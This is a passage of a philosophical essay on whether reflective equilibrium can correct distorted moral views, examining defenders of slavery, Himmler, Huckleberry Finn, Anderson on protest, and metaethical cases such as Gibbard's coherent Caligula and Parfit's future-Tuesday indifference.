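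This is a strong argument against Oskar because it starts from one of his three decent judgements. McPherson describes Hapless, who has less to start from. She believes that suffering does not matter if it will happen on a future Tuesday, an example McPherson takes from Parfit. She has heard that this distinction is arbitrary, but that does not move her. She could make her views more coherent by her own standards, which would let her keep her belief about Tuesdays, or she could adopt more reasonable views for no reason that makes sense to her. The second change would be an improvement, but it would look to her like an alarming conversion.

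A person may even accept the premises of a good argument and still fail to respond to it. McPherson recalls that as a teenager he lost money to a friend over the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show. The friend had explained the correct answer, but McPherson bet against it anyway.

Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, is more hopeful about arguing with people on their own terms. He thinks that most moral and philosophical positions, including his own, are so poorly constructed that they fail under close questioning. People keep them by refusing to look at the flaws, as Euthyphro does when he remembers an appointment after Socrates has refuted him. If so, people with distorted values are usually easier to correct than Martin or Hapless, provided they stay for the whole conversation.

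Millgram also discusses a proposal by Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji for people whose views are harder to change from the inside. Fisch and Benbaji suggest that a person can hear the criticisms of someone she trusts as if they were her own. This only helps if she trusts the right critic, and Oskar trusts his old teacher. Knight proposes that people seek out experiences that make up for the biases in their upbringing. For instance, a white middle-class man might watch a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, but he must first suspect that his upbringing left something out.

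Millgram himself suggests treating equilibrium as a sign that it is time to try out opposing views, rather than as proof that one's views are sound. This would keep Oskar thinking when he would otherwise stop. But it would also require a decent person with settled views to try out Oskar's, so it gives neither of them guidance on which way to revise their views.

### Whether the method is empty

Defenders of wide equilibrium have answered several criticisms by adding them to the list of things a person should consider. Singer objected that this makes the method "close to vacuous". Joseph Raz thought the method merely returned us to the usual arguments about which theories and ways of arguing are best, and was therefore "not a method in moral philosophy at all".

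Philosophers disagree about whether to trust intuitions about particular cases, whether to prefer general principles, and whether psychology can discredit either. McPherson argues that a moral method should help to settle these disputes, but that wide equilibrium only requires us to consider all reasonable arguments, including arguments about method. For example, Greene has argued that many judgements about duties and rights are rationalisations of emotional responses. McPherson thinks Greene's argument is unsound but reasonable enough that the method requires us to consider it. The method doesn't settle whether we should accept the argument, even though accepting it would mean throwing out many of the judgements we started with.

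Scanlon grants that the charge is "largely correct" but thinks it is less damaging than it seems. As he sees it, reflective equilibrium treats judgements and principles of every kind equally, so it does not allow us to treat some of them as justified in advance on another basis or to leave out any class of considered judgements. A philosopher who derives all of ethics from one supposedly self-evident axiom is therefore not using the method. According to the encyclopedia, Brandt, R. M. Hare and Elizabeth Anderson have all proposed rival methods, which would be hard to do if reflective equilibrium excluded nothing. Knight thinks Raz asks for too much, because no method can choose between moral views without relying on somebody's judgement.

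Scanlon shows that reflective equilibrium has some content. But his rules determine which considerations people may weigh against each other, and people with distorted values go wrong in deciding which should prevail. Tersman's reply to Singer has the same limitation. A person may revise her judgements in light of their origins, but Oskar also follows the method if he considers where his judgements came from and decides that those origins do not matter.

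McPherson considers an amended version of the method that restricts the starting judgements to *reasonable* ones, as Kelly and McGrath propose, and also requires people to revise them in reasonable ways. This would rule out Hapless's belief about Tuesdays. But almost everyone who thinks moral inquiry can succeed would accept this version, and they would still disagree about what is reasonable. If a defender of the method says that the argument about the drowning child *ought* to have changed Oskar's mind, she needs a standard of good moral reasoning that does not depend on what he finds convincing.

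## Slavery's defenders, Himmler and Huckleberry Finn

Oskar and Martin are invented, so a philosopher can give them whatever beliefs suit the argument. Real defenders of terrible practices made claims about biology, economics and history, many of them false, and they often held principles that conflicted with each other. If their conclusions depended on these faults, seeking wide reflective equilibrium could have led them to revise those conclusions.

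### A senator's case for slavery

In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina told the US Senate that slavery was "a positive good". He said the two races in the South differed in intellect as well as colour, and that every wealthy society had lived on the labour of some of its members. He also said slaves had better care in sickness and old age than the inmates of Europe's poorhouses.

Other slaveholders often compared slaves with Northern workers too. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson, a philosopher who studies how people changed their minds about slavery, describes "endless volumes" in which slaveholders claimed that slaves were happier than Northern workers. They said an owner would not cast his slaves out when the price of cotton fell. Anderson replies that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free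 workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved.

The table separates what Calhoun's argument says about people from what it assumes about how to treat them.

| What the argument needs | Kind of claim | What counts against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black people are by nature less able to run their own lives | Factual | Free black people ran theirs |
| Enslaved workers are better off than free ones | Factual | People escaped in only one direction |
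| Every wealthy society lives on some people's labour | Factual | Even if true, it does not follow that anyone must own the workers |
| Good care justifies owning people, whether or not they accept it | Moral | No fact by itself |

Calhoun would hardly have let a kind master own *him*. So he also had to claim that a white man's refusal to be a slave settles the matter and a black man's does not. He meant the supposed difference in intellect to justify treating the two refusals differently. If he had given up that belief, he would have had different rules for white and black people and no explanation for the difference.

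According to *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments*, many antislavery writers of the eighteenth century attacked the argument at this point by replying that slavery, not nature, had caused any inferiority people saw in the enslaved. But in doing so they conceded that the enslaved were inferior for the time being, and people sometimes used their reply to argue against freeing the enslaved at once.

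Someone who notices an inconsistency among their beliefs can remove it in more than one way. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, discusses William Henry Brisbane, a slaveholder who edited a pro-slavery newspaper. In 1835 he came across an argument against slavery that he could not refute without rejecting his own republican principles. The argument shook him, and he later freed his slaves. George Fitzhugh, a Virginia lawyer, gave up the principles instead. In *Sociology for the South* (1854) he denied that men are born equal, and he thought slavery suited white labourers too.

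Brisbane and Fitzhugh both made their views more consistent, but only Brisbane's views improved. Fitzhugh no longer needed a special rule for black people, so an opponent could not embarrass him by asking why white workers should be free. R. M. Hare's "fanatic" goes only slightly further, since he would accept his own principle even as its victim.

Anderson argues that reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists, because white abolitionists shared many of their opponents' authoritarian, biblical and racist premises. She thinks the Golden Rule did not settle the dispute either, since people disagreed about how to apply it. A slaveholder could sincerely say that if he were as helpless as he believed his slaves to be, he would want a master. Other defenders of slavery relied on scripture. Thornton Stringfellow, a Baptist minister in Virginia, argued from the fact that the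 Old Testament patriarchs had owned slaves, which no discovery about cotton prices or human intelligence would have disproved.

### Himmler's pity

Heinrich Himmler commanded the SS, the main police force of Nazi Germany, and ran the concentration camps where it murdered millions of people. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, argues that Himmler acted on a morality, meaning principles he sincerely accepted and found hard to live up to.

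Himmler told a meeting of SS generals that most of them knew what it was to see hundreds of corpses lying side by side, and praised them for having "remained decent fellows". He wanted his men to become neither heartless ruffians nor nervous wrecks. When his physician, Felix Kersten, protested that the Jews would suffer, Himmler agreed that the suffering would be great and said it would be a burden for him to bear. He had nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten put down to this inner conflict. Bennett concludes that Himmler felt sympathy but acted on his bad morality instead.

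Himmler justified murdering Jews partly with a false theory. He told Kersten that the Nazis had to "cleanse the soil" or it would never bear fruit, as if Jews endangered everyone else by existing. Without that belief, he would have lost his stated reason for killing them. But he also said in his speech to the generals that if 10,000 Russian women collapsed from exhaustion while digging an anti-tank ditch, this interested him only insofar as the ditch got finished. No false belief about the women explains that remark, since he knew they might collapse and did not care.

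Himmler's pity conflicted with his principles, but he regarded it as a burden he had to bear to do something great, much as a surgeon before anaesthetics might have regarded his discomfort at a patient's screams. If asked to make his outlook more coherent, he could have kept his principles and either gone on treating his pity this way or tried to get rid of it.

Bennett's other example, the eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards, apparently had no pity to get rid of. He believed that God justly condemns people to eternal torment. He argued that a punishment should be as bad as the crime, and that any crime against God is infinitely bad because God is infinitely excellent, so it deserves an infinite punishment. Edwards expected the saints in heaven to rejoice as they watched the damned suffer, because they would know that pity was out of place.

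Bennett calls Edwards's morality worse than Himmler's, although Edwards himself tormented nobody. It is also more coherent, because Edwards's principles agree with his judgements and with his background theory about God, and he expected people's feelings to agree with them too. A critic could challenge the theology, but Edwards would not have encountered any observation that contradicted it.

### Huck on the raft

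Huckleberry Finn, the boy who narrates Mark Twain's novel, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. Huck thinks he is helping Miss Watson's property escape, though she has never done him any harm. Then Jim says he will buy his children out of slavery, or steal them if he has to. This horrifies Huck, because the children belong to a man Huck doesn't even know.

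Huck decides to paddle ashore and report Jim. As he sets off, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has left, and Huck feels sick. Two slave hunters ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck says the man is white, and afterwards believes he did wrong because he was too weak to do right.

Bennett observes that Huck has principles and arguments for turning Jim in, and only a feeling against it. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) infers that a victory for sympathy, even when it is a good thing, is also a victory for irrationality over reason. Huck also makes no obvious mistake about Jim, since he knows that Jim wants to be free and loves his children. His mistake is to think that one person can own another, a belief shared by everyone around him in rural Missouri.

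If Huck had tried to make his beliefs cohere, he would probably have overcome his reluctance and reported Jim. His principles about property, honesty and gratitude are consistent with one another and with his judgement that he ought to tell. Only his reluctance conflicts with them.

Huck's decision to betray Jim meets Rawls's conditions for considered judgements better than his sympathy for Jim does. Huck is upset when he feels for Jim, he has no confidence in the feeling, and he is hardly impartial about a friend. But once he decides to report Jim, he feels "easy, and happy, and light as a feather". He is calm and confident, and he expects no reward.

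A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that Huck's sympathy is one of the things he has to reconcile. If he had turned the feeling into even a hesitant judgement that it would be wrong to hand Jim over, he would have had a reason to doubt the principle that people can be property. Rechnitzer and Schmidt's version of the method would allow this judgement, and DePaul's gives weight to what people learn from experience and literature. Peter Coveney, who wrote an introduction to the novel, describes Huck as torn between two moralities rather than between morality and a feeling.

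Bennett does not count sympathy as a moral judgement, but he thinks people should test their principles against it. Someone may see what a principle leads to and no longer be able to believe it. Bennett's example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. Huck never considers revising his principles. He cannot imagine a morality other than the one he was taught, so he gives up on morality and resolves to do whatever "come handiest at the time".

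The defender's reply shows how a more reflective Huck could have reached a better view, but not that he would have. He would first have had to treat his sympathy as a sign of what was right, and everyone he knew would have called it a weakness. Sympathy sometimes is a weakness, as in Bennett's example of a mother who should hand her sick child to the doctor even though he screams when she tries. Himmler thought of his own pity in much the same way. A method that admits feelings also admits bad ones, such as the disgust that many of Huck's neighbours would have felt at treating Jim as an equal.

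Philosophers also disagree about whether Huck deserves any credit. James Montmarquet thinks Huck deserves none, because Huck does not believe he ought to help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this and argues that many of our ordinary moral responses to other people do not depend on beliefs about what we ought to do. If so, a person can respond well to someone in front of him while the moral views he would defend on reflection remain bad.

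### Anderson on power and protest

Huck had spent days alone with Jim by the time his sympathy prevailed. John Newton, a slave-ship captain, spent far longer around enslaved people. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it.

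Anderson explains cases like Newton's by the effects of power. People who can force others to obey find it hard to tell what they want from what is right, and those they command are in no position to correct them. On Anderson's account, power affects how people see the facts and what they can imagine, as well as the principles they accept. In *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Tam sets out Anderson's evidence before disputing some of it.

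The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, an abolitionist, shows how this can happen to someone with good principles. He thought that slavery violated universal human rights, yet he proposed to keep most people born into it enslaved for decades. He imagined that if they were freed at once, they would form mobs and take revenge, and the plantations would collapse. He also imagined that masters who had raped and murdered slaves could teach the people they still enslaved to use freedom responsibly. But he demanded that women be given their rights immediately.

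Anderson takes this difference as a sign of bias. Reflective equilibrium would have required Condorcet to explain it, but he could, because he did not expect women to form mobs. His principles and judgements were consistent because he had imagined facts that reconciled them.

Anderson doubts that more private reflection would correct such a bias. She thinks that takes what she calls contention, in which people challenge a rule by disrupting the way of life that depends on it. Enslaved people ran away, broke tools, left the plantation without a pass, and killed and ate their owners' pigs. In Britain, abolitionists petitioned Parliament and refused to buy sugar grown by enslaved people, which HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes as the most profitable plantation crop.

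Disruption makes powerful people listen because they can no longer carry on as before. It also gives them information, since a slaveholder who believes his workers are content has to explain why they keep leaving. In the French Caribbean and the American South, resistance drew the authorities' attention to the worst abuses, and they granted concessions such as free Saturday afternoons and a right to complain about violent masters.

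The abolitionists might have changed people's moral views without improving them. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes that we judge how a change came about rather than assume our own view is better. If people changed their views because they became less biased, we have some reason to trust the result. She compares this with double-blind drug trials. Blinding makes a trial's result more reliable but does not guarantee that it is true.

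We can therefore assess Oskar's outlook by asking whether he has ever had to answer to the people whose land he thinks settlers may take, rather than whether his views fit together. Mass protest alone would not be enough, since white Southerners also organised in large numbers to keep black children out of their schools. Anderson can reply that they were defending their own power, not challenging anyone else's. Who had the power is largely a question of fact, so Anderson need not simply assume that they were wrong. A more serious limitation is that some victims, such as infants and animals, cannot protest, however badly people treat them.

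### Whether Britain fits the account

Tam agrees that British abolition was moral progress and that the campaign was crucial to it, but she disputes how Anderson describes the campaign. Anderson's theory requires the oppressed to take part directly and as equals. But most of the people who signed petitions and gave up sugar between 1787 and 1807 were white Britons. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano wrote against slavery and formed their own group, the Sons of Africa, but they were a small minority.

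Enslaved people had also rebelled throughout history, so rebellion alone cannot explain why the trade ended when it did. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that slaves attacked slavery in many civilisations, but no lasting moral campaign against it arose until Britain's in the eighteenth century. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says the American Revolution and its aftermath created the circumstances for that campaign. If he is right, the correction Anderson describes depended a good deal on luck.

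Tam also objects that the British public did not need its moral beliefs corrected, because people already knew slavery was wrong. She argues that the trade's defenders mostly avoided questions of justice and talked about the economy. Newton may have changed his mind before the campaign began, although he did not publish his account of the trade until 1788. In her view, people were held back by a shared expectation about what Britons did and took pride in. The campaigners succeeded by persuading them that the trade dishonoured the nation.

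Anderson's account is more convincing about those who profited from slavery than about the wider public. Tam herself thinks people like Newton were very probably blinded by their interests. HistPhil attributes the campaign's revival after the French Revolution to both activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people across the Atlantic.

If Tam is right about everyone else, reflective equilibrium would not have helped them much, because their equilibrium would already have included the judgement that slavery was wrong, and they would still have gone on consuming sugar produced by slaves.

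### Whose judgements a public version takes in

If private reflection leaves a person's biases in place, one remedy is to bring other people's judgements into reflective equilibrium. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* (Baderin, 2017) compares four versions of the method by who supplies the principles, who supplies the judgements and who adjusts them.

| Version | Principles come from | Judgements come from | Who adjusts them |
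| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual (Daniels, DePaul, Scanlon) | The philosopher | The philosopher | The philosopher |
| Strongly public (Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit) | Both | Both | The philosopher, perhaps with the public |
| Public principles (David Miller) | The public | The philosopher | The philosopher |
| Public judgements (early Rawls) | The philosopher | The public | The philosopher |

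Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed people about disadvantage and revised their own theory in response. Baderin thinks their version of reflective equilibrium expects too much of the public. She prefers to take judgements about particular cases from the public and leave the rest to the philosopher. She wants the public to judge cases because a philosopher who has spent years defending a principle may judge new cases to suit it, whereas most people have no theory to protect.

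Asking the public for its judgements may correct a philosopher's attachment to her theory, but not a prejudice that the public shares. Huck's neighbours had no philosophical system, but their judgements about runaway slaves reflected a principle about property that they had all learned. If a philosopher had asked a thousand white Missourians whether Huck should report Jim, their answers would have made her more confident in the wrong view.

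The result also depends on who counts as part of the public. In 1860 more than half the people of South Carolina were slaves. A survey of everyone in the state would have produced very different judgements from a survey of its voters. But a philosopher who thought like Calhoun would have surveyed only the voters, because he would already have decided that the slaves' refusal didn't matter.

Suppose she includes everyone. The enslaved and their owners both have a stake in the answer, so she might be tempted to discount both under Rawls's conditions. But any mistakes the enslaved make are unlikely to be the same as the owners'. An owner who consults only other owners hears from people who share his interest. When enslaved people contradict him, he learns that at least one side must be wrong, which he could not have learned from other owners.

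In the versions of reflective equilibrium where the philosopher does the adjusting, Calhoun could collect the testimony of every slave in his state and still conclude that they did not understand their own interests. Anderson wants the powerless to be able to make claims that the powerful cannot dismiss in this way, so she would have to give them some control over the outcome, not only survey their views. Baderin, however, treats reflective equilibrium as a way of finding moral truths, and the power to block a conclusion does not make anyone's judgement more likely to be true. That power may still give others better reason to accept the resulting arrangement.

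### How much depended on the errors

Calhoun and Condorcet both had false beliefs about the enslaved, and Himmler had false beliefs about the Jews. These mistakes are easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether they led the men to their conclusions or whether the men made them because they wanted those conclusions. Philosophers choose such men because they make good examples, so we cannot infer from these cases how often terrible practices have rested on mistakes.

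People's response to changed facts gives some evidence, because they found a new factual belief to support the old conclusion. After emancipation, many freed people worked shorter hours, and food production fell. White observers, including abolitionists, took this as proof that freed people were not fit for freedom. Anderson points out that freed people were growing food for their own families, recovering from injuries and spending time at home. The same observers admired white men for being their own bosses.

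Brisbane's case went differently because he already accepted principles that condemned slavery and took them seriously enough to be troubled. Many slaveholders may have held similar principles. If they had thought that a black man's suffering did not matter, they would not have needed to claim that he was happy. Their bad arguments suggest that they felt some need to justify themselves to people who thought such suffering mattered, and perhaps to themselves.

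Himmler's remark about the ditch is different. An expert on race could have told him that his theories about Jews were nonsense, but the remark itself contained no factual error to correct. He made it openly to his generals and did not pretend that the women were content, dangerous, or incapable of feeling exhaustion.

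## Whether a perfectly consistent Caligula has reason to torture

Himmler had many false beliefs, so his case does not test whether values alone can be mistaken. To test that, philosophers have imagined people who know all the facts, never contradict themselves and still want terrible things. Such a person may be in perfect equilibrium and still be wrong about morality if moral truth does not depend on what anyone accepts, but if there is no such truth, it is hard to say what his mistake is.

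In that case it is also hard to say why anyone should want equilibrium. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes ethics without independent truths as "map-making with no territory". One common answer is that people prefer their values to be consistent. Another is that inconsistency can cost them money. A woman who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea might pay a little for each exchange and end up with the tea she started with. Carlsmith finds both answers unsatisfying. Neither favours decent values, since a cruel man's values can be as consistent as anyone else's.

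### A Nazi who would accept his own death

R. M. Hare thought that logic could do more than this. As a non-cognitivist, he took moral judgements to express attitudes (in his version, prescriptions) rather than to state facts. But he thought the word "ought" limits what people can prescribe. Someone who says that a person ought to do something must say the same about every situation with the same properties, including one in which the two have changed places.

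In one of Hare's examples, a creditor wants to send his debtor to prison but owes money himself. If he says that creditors ought to imprison people who do not pay, he has to agree that his own creditor ought to imprison him. He can't accept that, so he gives up the judgement.

Hare also considered a Nazi he called a fanatic, who thinks that all Jews should die and would accept his own death if he proved to be Jewish. Unlike the creditor, the fanatic asks for no exemption for himself.

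Hare believed he could answer the fanatic. He argued that a Nazi who fully imagined being Jewish would acquire the preferences he would have in that position, including a very strong preference to stay alive. The Nazi would then have to weigh everyone's preferences together, and the victims' preferences would prevail. This reasoning led Hare to preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible.

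In *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism*, Richard Chappell (2008) objects that I can know what I would want in some situation without now wanting it for that situation. The Nazi can admit that he would oppose the killing if he were Jewish and still want it to go ahead in that case. Decent people also reject some of the preferences they imagine having. Chappell can imagine being a racist, but he doesn't want his racist self to get his way. He hopes this self would meet a greater variety of people and change.

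Hare knew the difference between these two attitudes, but he thought nobody could fully imagine having a preference without acquiring it. That claim is plausible for pain, since someone who imagines a burn without feeling averse to it probably hasn't imagined it very well, but Chappell's example of the racist makes it much less plausible for ideals.

In the discussion of Chappell's post, a reader suggested that the Nazi has not universalised his judgement, because he does not give other people's interests the same weight as his own. Chappell replied that this makes preference utilitarianism part of the meaning of "universal", and that nobody who rejects preference utilitarianism has to accept that definition. He is right, because Hare's test catches people who make exceptions for themselves, and the Nazi does not do that.

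Peter Singer noticed that non-cognitivism might still help Hare. If moral judgements do not state facts, the Nazi cannot claim that his ideals are objectively better than his victims' wish to live. But Chappell points out that, on the same theory, he doesn't need to claim this, because preferences require no justification.

### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

A real Nazi would also have false beliefs about Jews. The philosopher Allan Gibbard removed this complication by imagining an "ideally coherent Caligula", named after the Roman emperor known for his cruelty. This Caligula aims to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has made no factual mistakes, and his aims and beliefs are entirely consistent.

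Derek Parfit's example, which McPherson borrowed for Hapless, concerns a man who cares about his own pleasures and pains much as other people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony on Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. If he needed an operation without anaesthetic and it was Wednesday in Tokyo, he would fly to Honolulu, where it was still Tuesday, to have it there. He knows that the agony will hurt and that he will be the one to feel it.

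Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational. He and others have used such cases against subjectivism, the view that people's reasons depend on what they want or care about. If subjectivism is true, Caligula seems to have a reason to torture people, and the other man seems to have no reason on Monday to avoid the next day's agony. Both conclusions seem absurd, so the objectors infer that reasons must depend on something else.

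Subjectivists have tried to avoid the conclusion about agony. *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) discusses David Sobel's proposal that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. Agony is by definition a state that a person dislikes while she is in it. So the man will have a reason on Tuesday to want the agony to stop, and therefore has a reason on Monday to prevent it.

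Shemmer, who is also a subjectivist, thinks that Sobel's justification is circular. Sobel says that people who follow his principle serve their own concerns, but the dispute is about whether *future* concerns should count now. The principle can also require too much. If a scholar will one day lose all his intellectual interests and care only about getting rich, Sobel's principle gives him a reason to start working on his fortune today, even though such a life does not attract him at all.

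Even if Sobel is right, his principle gives Caligula no reason to spare his victims. It concerns pain that a person will later feel himself, and Caligula will never feel the pain he causes other people.

### Street's answer

Sharon Street, a philosopher at New York University, accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula would have reason to torture, a conclusion the objectors find absurd. Her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) calls people like him "ideally coherent eccentrics" and argues that they are much less of a problem for her view than they seem.

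Her view is Humean constructivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Humean constructivists think that reflection alone cannot supply any particular moral content. People's reasons follow from the values they happen to start with, together with the facts. Claims about reasons are therefore true or false only relative to someone's practical point of view. Caligula's values favor torture, so from his point of view he has a reason to torture.

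Street first asks whether we have really imagined such a person. The description is only a sentence long, and we tend to fill it in with an ordinary human being, an emperor who enjoys cruelty but also wants admiration, fears assassination and loves his sister. Torture would frustrate many of that man's values, so he probably has reasons to stop even on Street's view. The ideally coherent Caligula, after thinking everything through, must have no affection, shame or wish for company that would count decisively against what he does, which makes him more like an intelligent alien that hunts people for sport than like any emperor.

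The same is true of Martin. If he keeps his belief in random killing because he has no belief in human rights that conflicts with it, he is much stranger than the man we first imagined.

Street then argues that once we picture the alien instead of the emperor, it no longer sounds absurd to say that he has a reason to torture. Saying so means that his values support torture when he has overlooked nothing, not that we approve of him.

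This still sounds wrong to many people, partly because "reason" often suggests a *moral* reason. Angra Mainyu, a commenter on exapologist's blog post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013), reports that Street asks readers to set aside their intuitions about moral reasons and consider what Caligula has reason to do overall. The commenter finds it implausible that Caligula would stop being a bad person if people's attitudes changed. If that is right and Street is right about reasons, torture may be wrong whatever anyone values, yet Caligula may still have no reason to avoid it. The commenter is not sure whether this is a problem. It would make wrongness matter much less than most people suppose, since someone could agree that an act was wrong and still sensibly ask why that should concern him.

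Street finally argues that Caligula's reasons are not ours. His reason to torture children gives us no reason to let him, and our values give us excellent reasons to lock him up. Our values do not lose their hold on us just because others are possible. Street compares moral commitment to love. A woman may know that she would have married someone else if she had missed a train, and love her husband no less. Michael Bratman has replied that we should distinguish the force of love from its authority. Love may drive a man to lie in court for his brother, but that does not settle whether he has good reason to lie.

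Other philosophers have tried to keep most of Street's view without her verdict on Caligula. The blogger Exapologist suggests that reasons might depend on the basic values of a species. On this view, a human Caligula would have reasons to be kind that an alien would not. But people's basic values vary too, as Exapologist acknowledges, and it is unclear why a man who shares none of his neighbours' values should have the reasons those values support.

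James Lenman, another Humean, thinks that people have to work out together how they may treat one another, and that such deliberation would rule out torture for fun. He sees the problem with Caligula as a breakdown of politics rather than a flaw in his reflection. Lenman's view explains why no community could agree to live by Caligula's aims. It gives a reason not to torture to people who want to live by rules they can share with others, but Caligula does not want to live that way.

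Street herself has since looked for something that might apply to everyone. In work from 2016 that draws on Buddhism, she suggests that every agent faces the problem of attachment and loss, and that an ethics of compassion might solve it. On her account, people who identify with awareness itself rather than with any particular life have nothing of their own to lose. Caligula has this problem too, since his victims die or escape. But he would have to see giving up his cruelty as a solution, and he might instead see it as his greatest loss.

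### Whether Tuesday's pain still hurts

Street deals with Parfit's man in the same way, by asking for more detail. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell describes the two versions of the case that Street considers.

In one version, the man's indifference ends when Tuesday begins. At midnight he is horrified to find that he has booked an agonising operation for that day, and he tries to cancel it. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. This makes the case harder to judge, because it now looks like one person harming another.

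In the other version, the man is just as indifferent on Tuesday itself. Street calls him Indy and imagines that evolution has made him detached from pain every seventh day, like a monk who can walk calmly over hot coals. If Indy does not suffer on Tuesdays, it makes sense for him to schedule his operations then.

Chappell thinks this changes Parfit's example, in which the man is supposed to discount pain *because* it falls on a Tuesday. If Indy woke up in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because his pain no longer bothered him. So he may care about the difference in how pain feels, and the day of the week would be a coincidence.

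Chappell proposes a test in which we offer Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, and use a machine to make sure the Tuesday experience feels as bad as it would on any other day. If necessary, the machine convinces him that it is Wednesday, so he does not become detached. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he really is indifferent to it, and he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

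This is a good objection to Street's use of Indy, because she made him seem reasonable by taking away his suffering, but it does not refute her general view. She can still say that a man who prefers intense suffering, and would prefer it however long he thought about it, is not mistaken but only very unlike us. Chappell relies on the intuition that such a man is making a mistake, and Street thinks that intuitions about such people are less trustworthy the less those people resemble anyone we know.

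The objection also makes her treatment of Caligula less persuasive. More detail about Indy changed how much pain there was, but no amount of detail about Caligula makes his victims suffer less. Even if we give him an alien's body and evolutionary history, the child he is torturing is still an ordinary child. People who think the child's pain is a reason for him to stop are mostly thinking about the child, so they have little cause to change their minds when they learn how strange he is.

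### Whether valuing anything means valuing people

Christine Korsgaard, the best-known Kantian constructivist, agrees with Street that there are no moral facts for us to discover. But she thinks an ideally coherent Caligula is impossible. Gibbard introduced the example while discussing her work.

Her argument starts from people's ability to step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. To answer, they need some conception of who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Camille, who values herself as an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover. Each of these identities gives her reasons and obligations, but only if she endorses it on reflection.

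Korsgaard then argues that Camille needs some such identity because she is a reflective being who cannot act without reasons. So when she treats her reasons as good ones, she also treats it as important that she is this kind of being. Korsgaard calls this capacity for rational reflection "humanity". Camille has to value it in herself if she values anything, and since other people have the same capacity, she has to value it in them too.

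If this is right, Caligula has contradicted himself. He thinks suffering is worth causing because he has chosen it as his end, so he treats his own power to choose ends as a source of value. His victims have the same power, but he treats theirs as worthless. Korsgaard similarly argues that a Mafioso cannot justify his way of life by principles that hold for everyone. Wide reflective equilibrium could then correct any agent, however bad his starting point, because everyone who values anything has already accepted the premise that implies cruelty is wrong.

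The main objection is that something can be a condition of value without being valuable. A war memorial would have no value if there had been no war, but this does not make the war good. Likewise, nothing might matter to Caligula if he could not reflect, but it would not follow that he must value that ability. And even if he valued it in himself, he might not value it in others. A father who values his children because they are his is not inconsistent if he cares less about the children next door.

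Korsgaard replies that her principles are constitutive of rational agency, meaning nobody can be an agent without conforming to them. On her view, someone who does not govern himself by universal principles is not fully an agent, just as a building that cannot shelter anyone is not a house. But Caligula makes plans, adjusts them to the facts and carries them out. David Enoch asks why, if this does not count as agency, anyone should care about being an agent. Caligula might be content as a "shmagent", Enoch's word for someone who does much the same things as an agent without meeting Korsgaard's standard.

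### Whether rational people would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith thinks that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and she deliberates correctly. Much of this deliberation consists in making her desires more coherent and unified, which Smith models on reflective equilibrium.

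Street might agree so far, but Smith adds that when people talk about reasons, they assume that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things to happen in the same circumstances. A reason that held for Caligula alone would not be a reason in this sense. If fully rational people would converge on kindness, Caligula must not be fully rational, even if he seems coherent to himself. If they would not converge on anything, nobody, including Caligula, has reasons of the kind Smith describes.

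As evidence that people would converge, Smith cites the fact that moral argument has already ended some deep disagreements, such as the one about slavery. He also considers a successful criminal who thinks he has a reason to get rich no matter how much it harms other people. Smith calls him arrogant for trusting his own opinion when almost everyone who has thought about the matter disagrees.

Enoch objects that coherence gives us no reason to expect convergence. Desires can be unified in many ways, and Caligula's are about as unified as desires can be. Freivogel's simulations support this objection, since different starting points often led to different equilibria. The example of slavery is also weaker evidence for convergence if Anderson is right that protest and disruption caused much of the change. And if an argument convinces people who share some decent values, that is little evidence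 that it would convince someone who has none.

Smith could reply that a fully rational person also responds correctly to reasons, so she would recognize that another person's pain is a reason not to cause it. Rational people's desires would then converge, but Smith could no longer explain reasons by what rational people would want, because he would first need to know what the reasons are to say who is rational.

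Enoch also asks why an idealised person's desires should matter. We prefer a working thermometer to a broken one because the temperature does not depend on the thermometer, and a working one registers it more accurately. Smith cannot say that idealised desires register value more accurately, because on his account there is no value independent of those desires for them to register.

### Coherent and mistaken

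Moral realists hold that Caligula is perfectly coherent but wrong. On their view, his victims' pain is a reason for him to stop, even if no amount of reflection could bring him to see it. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks that certain facts simply are reasons, and that "there won't be any illuminating explanation" of what makes them so.

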